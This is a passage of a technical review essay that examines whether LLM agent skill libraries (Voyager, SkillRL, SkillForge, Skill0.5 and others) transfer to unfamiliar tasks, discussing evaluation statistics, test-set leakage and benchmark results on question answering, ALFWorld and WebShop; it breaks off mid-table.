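# Do the learned skill libraries of LLM agents work on tasks unlike those they were learned from?

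## Skill libraries, and how to test whether they carry over

A skill library is a store of reusable instructions or code that an AI agent can load while it works on a task. The agent usually writes the entries itself from earlier attempts, though people write them too. With a skill library, an agent can improve with practice without any change to its underlying language model. Most of the research is very recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on and around the subject, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. Testing whether a skill helps on tasks unlike those it was learned from takes more care than testing whether it helps at all.

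In this literature, an agent is a large language model that is given a goal and takes actions to reach it, such as running commands, clicking through web pages or steering a simulated robot. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The model alone only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), gives it the task, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including everything the agent saw and did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and scaffold together. A skill's effect should likewise be attributed to the particular combination of model and scaffold that used it.

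Li counts six kinds of object that are called "skills", including program functions, written lessons, packaged folders and small sets of extra model weights. Here a skill is a reusable piece of guidance or code, written from experience or by a person, that an agent loads while solving a task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single fixed operation, such as a web search, a plan serves only one task, and a memory records what happened. A skill contains a procedure, and the paper's formal definition gives it four parts: a condition for when it applies, the procedure itself, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface for the agent to call it.

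In the format that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes, a skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The agent always sees the name and a short description of every installed skill, and opens the rest only when a skill looks relevant. A skill for PDF forms, for example, includes a script that extracts the form fields, which the agent can run without reading the script. The agent may therefore never open a good procedure that has a poor description, so a library can fail on a new task even though it contains the right skill.

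### The cycle, as Voyager ran it

Most skill libraries grow by the same cycle. The agent attempts a task, writes down what worked, stores it, and retrieves it for reuse when a similar task comes up. The standard early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up raw materials and craft them into better and better tools.

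In each cycle, GPT-4 received a description of the agent's inventory and surroundings and proposed an achievable next task. It wrote a short program to carry out the task. The game ran the program and returned errors and messages (for example, that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks), and GPT-4 revised the code. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had completed the task. If so, the program went into the library. After four rounds without success, the agent moved on to another task.

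A cheaper model wrote a description of each program, and Voyager stored the program under an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrived, Voyager retrieved the five programs with the nearest embeddings and added them to GPT-4's prompt. New programs could call old ones, so Voyager could build complex skills from simpler ones.

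Wang and colleagues then ran a test similar to those in many later papers. They emptied the agent's inventory, put the agent in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 prompting rounds. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, an existing general-purpose agent they had adapted to the game. The table shows the number of successes, with the average number of prompting rounds in brackets.

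| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Voyager without a library | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |
| AutoGPT without a library | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

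Voyager solved new tasks almost as reliably without its skill library as with it, succeeding in eleven of twelve attempts without it and all twelve with it. The library did make Voyager faster, cutting the rounds of prompting per task from about 30 to about 19. The paper's abstract contrasts Voyager, which solves new tasks with its library, with other techniques that "struggle to generalize". Without the library, AutoGPT and two other agents did each fail all twelve attempts, but comparing them with Voyager doesn't isolate the library's effect. The library also helped AutoGPT, which is arguably more interesting because AutoGPT had not produced it. Three attempts per task is thin evidence for the library's effect on either agent.

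Voyager's result applies to new tasks under the same rules. The new world had a different map, inventory and target items, but the crafting rules, the model and the programming interface stayed the same, so a working program for smelting iron on one Minecraft map would work just as well on another.

### What "out of distribution" leaves open

Researchers usually describe tests like this in terms of distributions, meaning the sources from which tasks come. An in-distribution test uses new tasks of the same source and kind as the training tasks. An out-of-distribution test uses tasks that differ. The second phrase means nothing until one says in what respect they differ, and the candidates are not much alike:

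- The task instance: the same sort of edit, on a spreadsheet the agent has not seen. Most papers count this as in-distribution.
- The task type: an agent that practised heating food now has to clean and put away a pan.
- The dataset: questions of a similar form, from a collection that other people built in another way.
- The website or environment: a different shop, robot simulator or code repository.
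- The same environment at a later date: a familiar website after a redesign, or next year's data.
- The executing model: one model wrote the skill and another now follows it.
- The size of the library: the skill is unchanged, but the agent has to find it among thousands.

The last three can matter a good deal, but they are easy to overlook because the tasks may look the same as before. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark study of coding agents, the gains shrank by two thirds when the agents were tested on a later year than the one they had tuned on. A skill library tuned to one year faces the same risk, though the study is not about skill libraries. The ranking of the agents also reversed when the researchers swapped the model, so a skill may not suit every model equally. Li's survey reports that simple retrieval can get worse as libraries grow, and that libraries in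 use go stale as tasks, tools and models change.

Some tests also change several things at once. Voyager's test changed both the world and the target items. If an experimenter changes both the website and the model and the score drops, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Labels also don't show how different the tasks are. Two question-answering datasets with different names may call for much the same search routine, while two chores in the same simulated kitchen may require almost entirely different skills.

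### Training gain, test gain and retention

Many of the libraries in this literature come from self-evolving skill methods, which repeatedly run an agent on training tasks and rewrite its skills based on the results. This process almost guarantees that training scores rise. Measuring how much of that gain carries over to new tasks requires four scores, with and without the skill on both the training tasks and the new ones. The no-skill baseline uses the same model and scaffold on the same tasks. The definitions below follow *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026), which tested six learning methods on six benchmarks with the same split.

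Training gain = training score with the skill − training score without it

Test gain = test score with the skill − test score without it

Retention = test gain − training gain

All three are in percentage points. Here is an invented example.

| | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 60 | 45 |
| With the skill | 80 | 52 |
| Gain | 20 | 7 |

Retention is 7 − 20 = −13, so 13 of the 20 points did not carry over. The second row alone would overstate this loss as 28 points (from 80 to 52), because it includes 15 points that the agent without any skill also loses (from 60 to 45). Those 15 points come from harder test tasks, and subtracting the baseline on each side removes them.

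Retention is easy to overinterpret. A person who wants to use the skill cares about the test gain, which is a worthwhile 7 points here. A skill that adds only 2 points in training and 2 in testing has a retention of zero but is less useful. A negative retention does show that the training score was a poor guide to performance on the test tasks. If the agent had scored 41 on the test tasks with the skill, below its 45 without it, the test gain would be −4. This would be negative transfer, in which a skill learned on some tasks lowers the score on others below the no-skill baseline.

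We should also expect negative retention because a self-evolving method keeps the versions that scored well in training, and some of them scored well by luck that won't recur on the test tasks. So even a library of perfectly general advice will tend to show a slightly inflated training gain, and therefore a retention somewhat below zero. Ceiling effects distort the measure too, since an agent that already solves 90 percent of the training tasks can gain at most 10 points there.

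### How much of a gain could be luck

All of these numbers rest on a finite set of tasks, often a small one. Suppose an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, and think of the tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of the score, roughly the typical distance between it and the rate the agent would reach on the whole pool, is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With a success rate near one half and 50 tasks, that comes to about 7 points. A gain is a difference between two such scores, and when the two agents worked on separate sets of tasks the errors combine as

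SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

or about 10 points here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who sets out these formulas for language models, uses the usual convention that a difference should exceed 1.96 standard errors before anyone takes it for real. So two separate sets of 50 tasks can distinguish a gain of about 20 points from no gain. The 7-point test gain in the invented example would be nowhere near.

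Running both agents on the same tasks helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to an exam. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's paper and another scores 60 percent on last year's, last year's paper may simply have been easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation is gone. In the formula, the shared difficulty of the tasks appears as a correlation *r* between the two agents' results:

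SE of the paired difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂ )

When *r* is 0.5 and each score has an error of 7 points, the error of the difference is 7 points instead of 10. This matches Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of a very large number of model pairs, that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of a single score. Pairing lowers the threshold for 50 tasks from 20 points to about 14, and there is little reason to leave it out because it takes no extra effort.

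Even when both agents attempt the same 50 tasks, a gain of a few points is too small to establish that a skill helps. Each task is worth 2 points, and only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails provide evidence about which agent is better. If the skill made no difference, each of these disagreements would be a coin toss. Suppose the agent with the skill solves two tasks that the other fails, and loses none. That is a gain of 4 points, but it is as likely by chance as two heads in a row. With one attempt per task, getting below the conventional 5 percent in a two-sided test takes at least six disagreements in the skill's favour, and six are enough only if none go the other way. The smallest gain that 50 tasks can establish in this way is therefore 12 points.

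Formulas for planning sample size lead to the same conclusion. Under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable, Miller calculates that an experimenter needs about 969 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 50 questions, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 13 points.

An agent's score can also vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built from three models and two scaffolds ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not remove it. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Many test sets in the skill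 literature are a tenth the size of theirs, which would make this variation about three times as large for the same agent.

Repeated attempts reduce that part of the error. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together can lower it from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But repeated attempts don't reduce the error from drawing a small, unrepresentative set of tasks, which shrinks only with more tasks.

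Tests of skill libraries need more tasks, and more varied ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when tasks share an origin. A score on 40 random SWE-bench tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the 40 tasks come from only two code repositories, the standard deviation rises to 9, and the score is about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. The effect is much larger for school mathematics problems made from templates, where the standard deviation is 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. Skill researchers often build test sets this way, with many tasks from a few websites or household layouts.

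Even these calculations somewhat understate the error for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard error bars are usually too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. Retention has the largest error because it is the difference between two gains, each with its own error. With 50 training tasks, 50 test tasks and a paired error of 7 points for each gain, the error of the retention is about 10 points, so the −13 in the invented example could be due to chance.

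Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. That is sound advice for a developer, but it suits comparisons of skill-writing methods much less well, because those methods often differ by only a few points. Some also feel that a handful of successes should count for a lot, because agent tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, where one solution settles the matter, but he argues that ordinary statistical standards apply once agents solve some of the tasks some of the time.

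### Keeping the test clean

Even with a large test set, the library has to be frozen during the test, so that the agent can read it but nobody, including the agent, can change it. Otherwise the agent can use notes from the first twenty-nine tasks on the thirtieth, and the score depends partly on the order of the tasks. Some researchers want to measure learning during the test, which is a legitimate experiment but doesn't show whether the old skills carried over.

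The no-skill baseline has to match the agent with the skill in everything else, including the model, scaffold, tools, time limit and number of attempts. If only the version with skills may check its work and try again, part of its gain comes from the second try. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, note that the skill benchmarks they reviewed hold the agent and its tools fixed and vary only the presence of the skill. But they see a gap in methods that use reinforcement learning, where rewards for success change the model's weights while the library grows. When such a system improves, the gain may come from the library or from the retrained model. To separate the two, researchers need to run the retrained model without its library, and also run the original model.

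The no-skill baseline is also needed to detect skills that make an agent worse. Jiang and colleagues cite results from SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks from many professions, in which curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points on average and skills that the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3.

Finally, the test tasks must not be used to write the skill or to choose between versions of it. The second requirement is easier to miss. If twenty versions of a skill are equally useless, and their scores on the same test tasks vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the twenty will score about 9 points above the true rate on average. An experimenter who picks that version and reports the same score is reporting a gain that doesn't exist. The usual precaution is to divide the tasks into three sets: training tasks to learn from, validation tasks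 to choose between versions, and test tasks that stay unused until the choice is final.

Setting test tasks aside is not always enough, because they can be variants of the tasks the skills were learned from. Qiu reports making this mistake with mathematics problems derived from 100 original questions, each with versions at up to three levels of difficulty. He first split the problems at random within each level. No template appeared in both sets, but nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions behind the first set also appeared in the second at another level of difficulty. A skill library tested on such a split would show excellent retention because its skills had been learned from other versions of the same questions. Qiu redid the split by original question, so that all versions of a question fell in the same set.

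## Question answering: SkillRL trained on two datasets and tested on seven

A common test of whether skills carry over is to train an agent on questions from two datasets and then test it on five more. Xia, Chen and colleagues tested SkillRL this way in *SKILLRL* (February 2026), and several later papers have reused both the test and their scores. SkillRL trains the model's weights along with its skill library, so a high score alone does not show that the library helped.

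### How SkillRL works

The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3, as its teacher. The small model first attempts tasks without any training, and the researchers keep both its successes and its failures. The teacher then extracts the decisions that led to each success and writes a short lesson about each failure, explaining where the attempt went wrong and what the agent should have done instead.

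These go into a two-level library. General skills are always in the agent's prompt. Task-specific skills cover one kind of task, and the agent retrieves up to six of them by comparing embeddings. Each skill has a name, a principle of a sentence or two and a note on when to apply it. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reuses SkillRL's library and gives the example of "Decompose Then Search", which tells the agent to break a question into minimal sub-questions and search for each one separately.

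Next, o3 writes worked examples in which an agent applies the skills, and Xia and colleagues fine-tune the small model on them. They include this step because a model gains little from skills it hasn't learned to use.

The main training then uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another and favours the better ones. SkillRL makes eight attempts per task. Each attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

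advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

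The library keeps growing during training. Every five steps, the agent attempts a set of validation tasks. If it succeeds on fewer than 40 percent of the tasks in a category, o3 reads a sample of the failures and writes up to three new skills to address them.

Because o3 writes skills from failures on the validation tasks, later scores on those tasks are closer to training scores than to test scores. Xia and colleagues don't state which set their final question-answering scores come from. Their learning curves for ALFWorld, a household benchmark where SkillRL's final score is 89.9 percent, do use the validation set. In *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call SkillRL's library "privileged" because it draws on held-out trajectories.

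The problem is easy to avoid. Lu and colleagues draw their validation questions from the training data. Tu and colleagues write all their skills from training experience. For question answering, they also report the test score at the last training step, so they could not have chosen the step that happened to score best.

### How different the datasets are

Xia and colleagues trained SkillRL on NQ and HotpotQA and tested it on those two and on TriviaQA, PopQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA contain questions that one lookup can answer, while the other four require the agent to combine several facts. Search-R1, a 2025 method that trains a model to use a search engine without skills, trains on the same two datasets as SkillRL.

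The five new datasets aren't very different from the two familiar ones. Both kinds of question occur in training. In Lu and colleagues' version of the test, which follows Search-R1, all seven datasets share one prompt and one search tool, and at each step the agent either writes a search query or gives its final answer. The answers are mostly short facts such as names and dates. The source text also overlaps, since HotpotQA and 2Wiki are both based on Wikipedia. The datasets differ in how people wrote the questions, how hard the questions are and which facts they ask about.

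The shift from the training datasets to the test datasets is fairly mild. Advice such as "Decompose Then Search" isn't tied to any dataset, so it would be surprising if it stopped working on 2Wiki. Although failing this test would cast serious doubt on a library, passing it is little evidence that the library would help with tasks that need a different procedure.

### The lead over EvolveR

The strongest earlier method in Xia and colleagues' comparison is EvolveR, which, like SkillRL, stores lessons from experience and trains the model to use them. The table gives the percentage of questions that SkillRL and EvolveR answered correctly. The numbers of questions come from *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

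| Dataset | Used in training | Questions | EvolveR | SkillRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | yes | 3,610 | 43.5 | 45.9 | +2.4 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 7,405 | 38.2 | 43.2 | +5.0 |
| TriviaQA | no | 11,313 | 63.4 | 63.3 | −0.1 |
| PopQA | no | 14,267 | 44.6 | 45.9 | +1.3 |
| 2Wiki | no | 12,576 | 42.0 | 40.3 | −1.7 |
| MuSiQue | no | 2,417 | 15.6 | 20.2 | +4.6 |
| Bamboogle | no | 125 | 54.4 | 73.8 | +19.4 |

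SkillRL's lead over EvolveR is slightly larger on the five datasets it wasn't trained on, but only because of Bamboogle. On the two training datasets, SkillRL averages 44.6 and EvolveR 40.9, a lead of 3.7 points. On the other five, the averages are 48.7 and 44.0, a lead of 4.7. Without Bamboogle, they are 42.4 and 41.4, a lead of 1.0.

The gap on Bamboogle is too large for the small number of questions to explain. Even if the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 6 points, and the gap is more than three times that. But this one unusual dataset decides the result. Its 125 questions count as much in an average over datasets as PopQA's 14,267.

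Xia and colleagues conclude that the search strategies are "task-agnostic" from their results on "tasks like TriviaQA and 2Wiki", the two datasets on which SkillRL scores slightly lower than EvolveR.

SkillRL also reports an overall average of 47.1, but the seven scores in its table average 47.5, so the reported figure slightly understates its performance.

Ge and colleagues average over questions instead of datasets, which reduces SkillRL's lead over EvolveR from 4.4 points (47.5 against 43.1) to 1.0 (46.8 against 45.8). PopQA, 2Wiki and TriviaQA largely determine the average over questions because they supply about three quarters of them. Neither weighting is obviously right, but an average over datasets fits the question of transfer better, because each new dataset is one new source, however many questions it contains. With only five new datasets, though, a conclusion that depends on the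 smallest one is fragile.

### Separating the trained weights from the library

SkillRL and EvolveR both use a skill library and both train the model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a library. That requires a comparison with the same training without skills, which Xia and colleagues don't include for question answering but Lu and colleagues do. Lu and colleagues also tested the untrained model with SkillRL's library in its prompt, which is the cleanest measure of a library's effect on these datasets.

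Lu and colleagues' own method, SKILL0, uses the library only during training. Training starts with five skill files in the prompt, then uses three, then none. SKILL0 builds on AgentOCR, which uses no skills and shows the model its history as an image to save space. The averages below, computed from their table, keep Bamboogle separate.

| Model of about 7 billion parameters | Two training datasets | Four other datasets | Bamboogle |
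|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no library | 13.1 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Untrained, SkillRL's library in the prompt | 15.0 | 21.5 | 24.8 |
| Trained with GRPO, no library | 44.4 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| SkillRL: trained and tested with a library | 44.6 | 42.4 | 73.8 |
| AgentOCR: trained without a library | 42.0 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| SKILL0: trained with a library, tested without | 41.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 |

Giving an untrained model the library adds about 2 points on the two training datasets and about 2 on the four others, so the gain is small but all of it carries over. GRPO alone adds about 31 points on the training datasets and 23 on the others, so most of its gain carries over. The transfer here comes mainly from the search skill that the model learned in its weights, with or without a library.

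On everything except Bamboogle, SkillRL is within half a point of GRPO without skills. Both score 46.8 when every question counts equally. The comparison isn't controlled, because Lu and colleagues' table repeats the scores from SkillRL's own paper and its rows mix text-only and vision versions of the base model. A matched baseline might score a few points lower or higher. Still, the published scores contain no clear evidence that SkillRL's library helps a trained model on the six large datasets.

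A smaller experiment had a similar result. Lu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a version of SkillRL without the initial fine-tuning or the new skills written during training. It scored below plain GRPO on all six large datasets, by an average of 2.3 points, but 31.7 points above it on Bamboogle. The full method might well do better, because the missing fine-tuning teaches the model to use skills.

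SkillRL's large gain on Bamboogle is hard to explain. Breaking a question into parts should help there, but it should also help on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, where SkillRL scores slightly below plain GRPO. The gain doesn't require a library during the test, since SKILL0 scores 66.9 without one. If the effect is real, it must come from what the model learned during training.

The Bamboogle scores are also odd. The benchmark has 125 questions, so a single pass can only give a multiple of 0.8. SkillRL's 73.8 falls between the scores for 92 correct answers (73.6) and 93 (74.4). In Lu and colleagues' main table, the Bamboogle scores for SkillRL and SKILL0 are not multiples of 0.8 at either model size, but all the others are. Averaging over several passes or using a slightly different set of questions could explain this. Either way, the researchers probably scored the skill-trained models somewhat differently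 from the baselines. It seems safer to leave Bamboogle out until someone reruns all of them under one procedure.

In their only ablation on question answering, Xia and colleagues replace the teacher, o3. When the small model does o3's job, the overall score drops from 47.1 to 35.7, below the 38.5 they list for Search-R1, which uses no skills. With Kimi-K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters, SkillRL scores 49.0 without o3 and 52.2 with it, compared with 23.6 before training.

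They infer that a model must be capable enough before it can write useful skills for itself. That may be true, but the teacher in SkillRL also writes the worked examples for fine-tuning, so part of the small model's 11.4-point loss may come from worse examples rather than worse skills. They also did not train Kimi-K2.5 without skills, so it is unknown how much of its large gain is due to the library.

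### SkillForge, SkillGraph and D2Skill

Three later methods change how the library works and use the same two training datasets.

Ge and colleagues' SkillForge starts from SkillRL's 41 question-answering skills and tracks each skill's running success rate. It drops skills whose rate falls below 40 percent after enough use, and another model rewrites those with middling rates. *SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) links skills that depend on one another or often succeed together, so that the agent receives them in a sensible order.

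Tu and colleagues' method, D2Skill, adds skills for single steps, such as what to do after a failed search. On each training task, the agent makes half its attempts with skills and half without, as a baseline. D2Skill rates the skills by the difference in results.

| Method | Two training datasets | Four other datasets | Bamboogle | Average over datasets | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
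| GRPO, no library | 44.4 | 41.9 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| EvolveR | 40.9 | 41.4 | 54.4 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| SkillRL | 44.6 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| SkillForge | 46.1 | 44.0 | 77.2 | 49.3 | 48.7 |
| SkillGraph | 46.4 | 43.8 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| D2Skill | 48.1 | 43.3 | not reported | – | – |

These averages are calculated from the individual dataset scores. For SkillGraph, Li and colleagues report 48.9 in their table and 48.6 in their text, and the dataset scores support 48.6. SkillForge has a higher average than SkillGraph when all datasets are weighted equally, but the two are level when all questions are weighted equally.

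SkillForge and SkillGraph beat plain GRPO by about 2 points on both the training datasets and the four others, so their modest advantage carries over. D2Skill's advantage falls from 3.7 points on the training datasets to 1.3 on the others, so most of it does not carry over, although D2Skill still does slightly better than SkillRL on the unfamiliar datasets. D2Skill averages 43.8 over the six datasets when the small model writes its own skills and 44.9 when o3 writes them. This 1.1-point drop is much smaller than SkillRL's drop without its teacher.

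Leads of this size could easily come from differences in training. Ge and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their margin of 0.3 points on the overall score covers only repeated tests of the same trained model. They also trained for 200 steps, while Xia and colleagues stopped at 150.

The choice of reinforcement learning method can change scores by far more than these leads. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares search agents built on the newer Qwen3-8B model. Search-R1 scored 63.8 on 2Wiki, and GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, scored 51.5. Neither uses a skill library. No two skill methods in the table above differ by that much on any of the large datasets. Both agents scored about 43 on Bamboogle, which makes the scores above 70 look even stranger.

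SkillForge's ablations give some idea of how much maintaining a library helps. The full method has a question-weighted score of 48.7. The score is 46.3 with SkillRL's original 41 skills left unchanged, 48.2 with only the rewriting turned off, and 47.9 with only the removal of skills turned off.

These differences call for caution because the version without rewriting also ends with 41 skills, though removing skills without adding any should have shrunk the library. If it kept the same 41 skills throughout, much of its 1.9-point advantage over the unchanged library may be variation between training runs.

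The records of discarded skills show more about why advice fails. Ge and colleagues classified 59 question-answering skills that SkillForge removed across several training runs. Forty imposed too rigid an order of steps, and seven called for search operations that didn't exist. Nearly half of the 59 had once been among the library's most reliable skills.

One skill was an instruction to add details such as a birth year or nationality when a name was ambiguous. A rewritten version required the agent to try three kinds of reformulation whenever its first results lacked evidence, even for simple questions. It succeeded only 21 percent of the time, and SkillForge removed it. Another version of the skill required the agent to confirm a person's or thing's identity with a search before going further, and it succeeded 70 percent of the time. These rates are rough guides to what each skill contributes,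 because they come from training tasks and SkillForge gives every skill in the prompt equal credit for a success.

None of the three papers reports how the trained model performs on question answering without its library. Tu and colleagues tested the model without the library only on household and shopping tasks, and Li and colleagues' ablations cover only those tasks too. Ge and colleagues' ablations change how SkillForge maintains the library but never remove it.

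## Household and shopping tasks: holding out whole task types

All seven question-answering datasets require much the same search procedure. Household chores vary more, and a researcher can hold out an entire type of chore from training. *Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this on ALFWorld, a widely used household benchmark, and also held out product categories on WebShop, a simulated online shop. SkillRL beat plain GRPO by 10.3 points on the types of chore used in training and by 1.9 points, or one task, on the held-out types.

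### ALFWorld's seen and unseen rooms

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a text version of a household simulator. The agent reads a description of what is in front of it, types a command such as "heat potato 2 with microwave 1" and reads the result. Every task belongs to one of six types. The table shows how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains.

| Type | What the agent has to do | Training | Test, seen rooms | Test, unseen rooms |
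|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Put an object in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Look | Examine an object under a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean | Wash an object, then put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat | Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool | Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick2 | Put two objects of one kind in a given place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
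| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The tasks in seen rooms repeat combinations of chore, object and room from training, but the number and positions of the objects differ. The unseen rooms have different layouts and furniture. Shridhar and colleagues call the first set of tasks in-distribution and the second out-of-distribution. They kept all six task types in both sets because they wanted to know whether an agent could cope in an unfamiliar house.

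New rooms are a serious change for an agent that has to recognise objects through a camera. Working from images, the paper's own agent, trained on all six task types, succeeded on 19 percent of tasks in seen rooms and 10 percent in unseen ones. In the text version, the success rate fell from 40 percent to 35. An agent trained only on Cool tasks did better in unseen rooms (91 percent) than in seen ones (76 percent). Agents with skill libraries normally use the text version, where advice about heating a potato should work equally well in any kitchen.

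Many researchers don't use the unseen rooms. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports results on the 140 tasks in seen rooms.

Scores on familiar task types are now close to 100 percent. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5 percent for an agent that jointly learns to select, use and write skills. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.3 percent for an agent with a library that revises old skills when they conflict with results. Both agents trained on all six task types, so neither score measures performance on a type the agent had not seen.

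### WebShop's random split

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping requests from crowd workers. The agent has to search, open product pages, choose options such as size and colour, and buy something. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

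One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles that are good in the rain and cost less than 90 dollars. It has two attributes, one option and a price limit. Buying a shoe of the right product type that meets every requirement except the colour earns a reward of 3/4. The success rate counts only purchases with a reward of 1, so this purchase would count as a failure.

Yao and colleagues randomly divided the requests into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing, so every kind of product in the test set is likely to appear in training too. They suggested that later researchers could split by product category instead, and Zhu and colleagues did so four years later.

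### What Zhu and colleagues held out

On ALFWorld, the agents trained on Pick, Cool and Clean tasks, with Look, Heat and Pick2 held out. All the trained agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model as in SkillRL. The skills came from SkillRL's library, which has 12 general skills and about five for each task type.

Some held-out types are further from the training types than others. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, count the minimum number of sub-goals each type requires. Clean, Heat and Cool all take five, and an agent that can cool a potato in a fridge needs to change little to heat one in a microwave. Look takes three but ends with switching on a lamp, which none of the training types involves. Pick2 takes eight, twice as many as Pick, and the agent has to remember that one object is still missing.

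### How Skill0.5 checks whether a skill helps

Skill0.5 trains general skills into the model's weights and keeps task-specific skills in the prompt. At each training step, the agent attempts every task in the batch eight times with up to three task-specific skills, and what happens next depends on its success rate.

If all eight attempts fail, the agent tries eight more times with the general skills added to its prompt. The model is then trained to reproduce any successful attempts without those skills in its prompt. If the agent sometimes succeeds, but no more often than its recent average, it gets ordinary GRPO training.

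On tasks where it does better than its recent average, the agent makes another eight attempts with no skills at all. The benefit of the skills is the success rate with them minus the success rate without them. Skill0.5 converts this into an adjustment and adds it to the GRPO advantage of every attempt made with skills:

adjustment = (benefit − recent average benefit) / standard deviation

Suppose the agent succeeds seven times out of eight both with and without the skills, so the skills' benefit is 0. If the recent average benefit is 0.25 and the standard deviation is also 0.25, the adjustment is −1. GRPO alone would give each success an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The adjustment lowers these to −0.62 and −3.65, so training makes even the successful attempts less likely. If the agent had succeeded in only three of the eight attempts without the skills, the adjustment would be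 +1 and each success with the skills would get +1.38.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a penalty for shortcuts, where the agent memorises what to do and ignores the skills. But the check gives the same penalty to an agent that has properly learned to wash a pan and so doesn't need instructions for it. That makes sense only if the agent will later have to follow unfamiliar instructions, since otherwise not needing the skills would be an advantage.

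D2Skill uses a similar comparison to rate its skills, while Skill0.5 uses it to change how much the model relies on them.

### The ALFWorld scores, counted in tasks

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so the table gives the number each agent solved. SimpleMem stores condensed memories of earlier attempts, and SLIM drops skills from its prompt during training once they no longer seem to help.

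| Agent | Training types (of 87) | Look (of 13) | Heat (of 16) | Pick2 (of 24) | All held-out types (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no skills | 18 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| GRPO, no skills | 70 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 23 |
| SimpleMem with GRPO | 62 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
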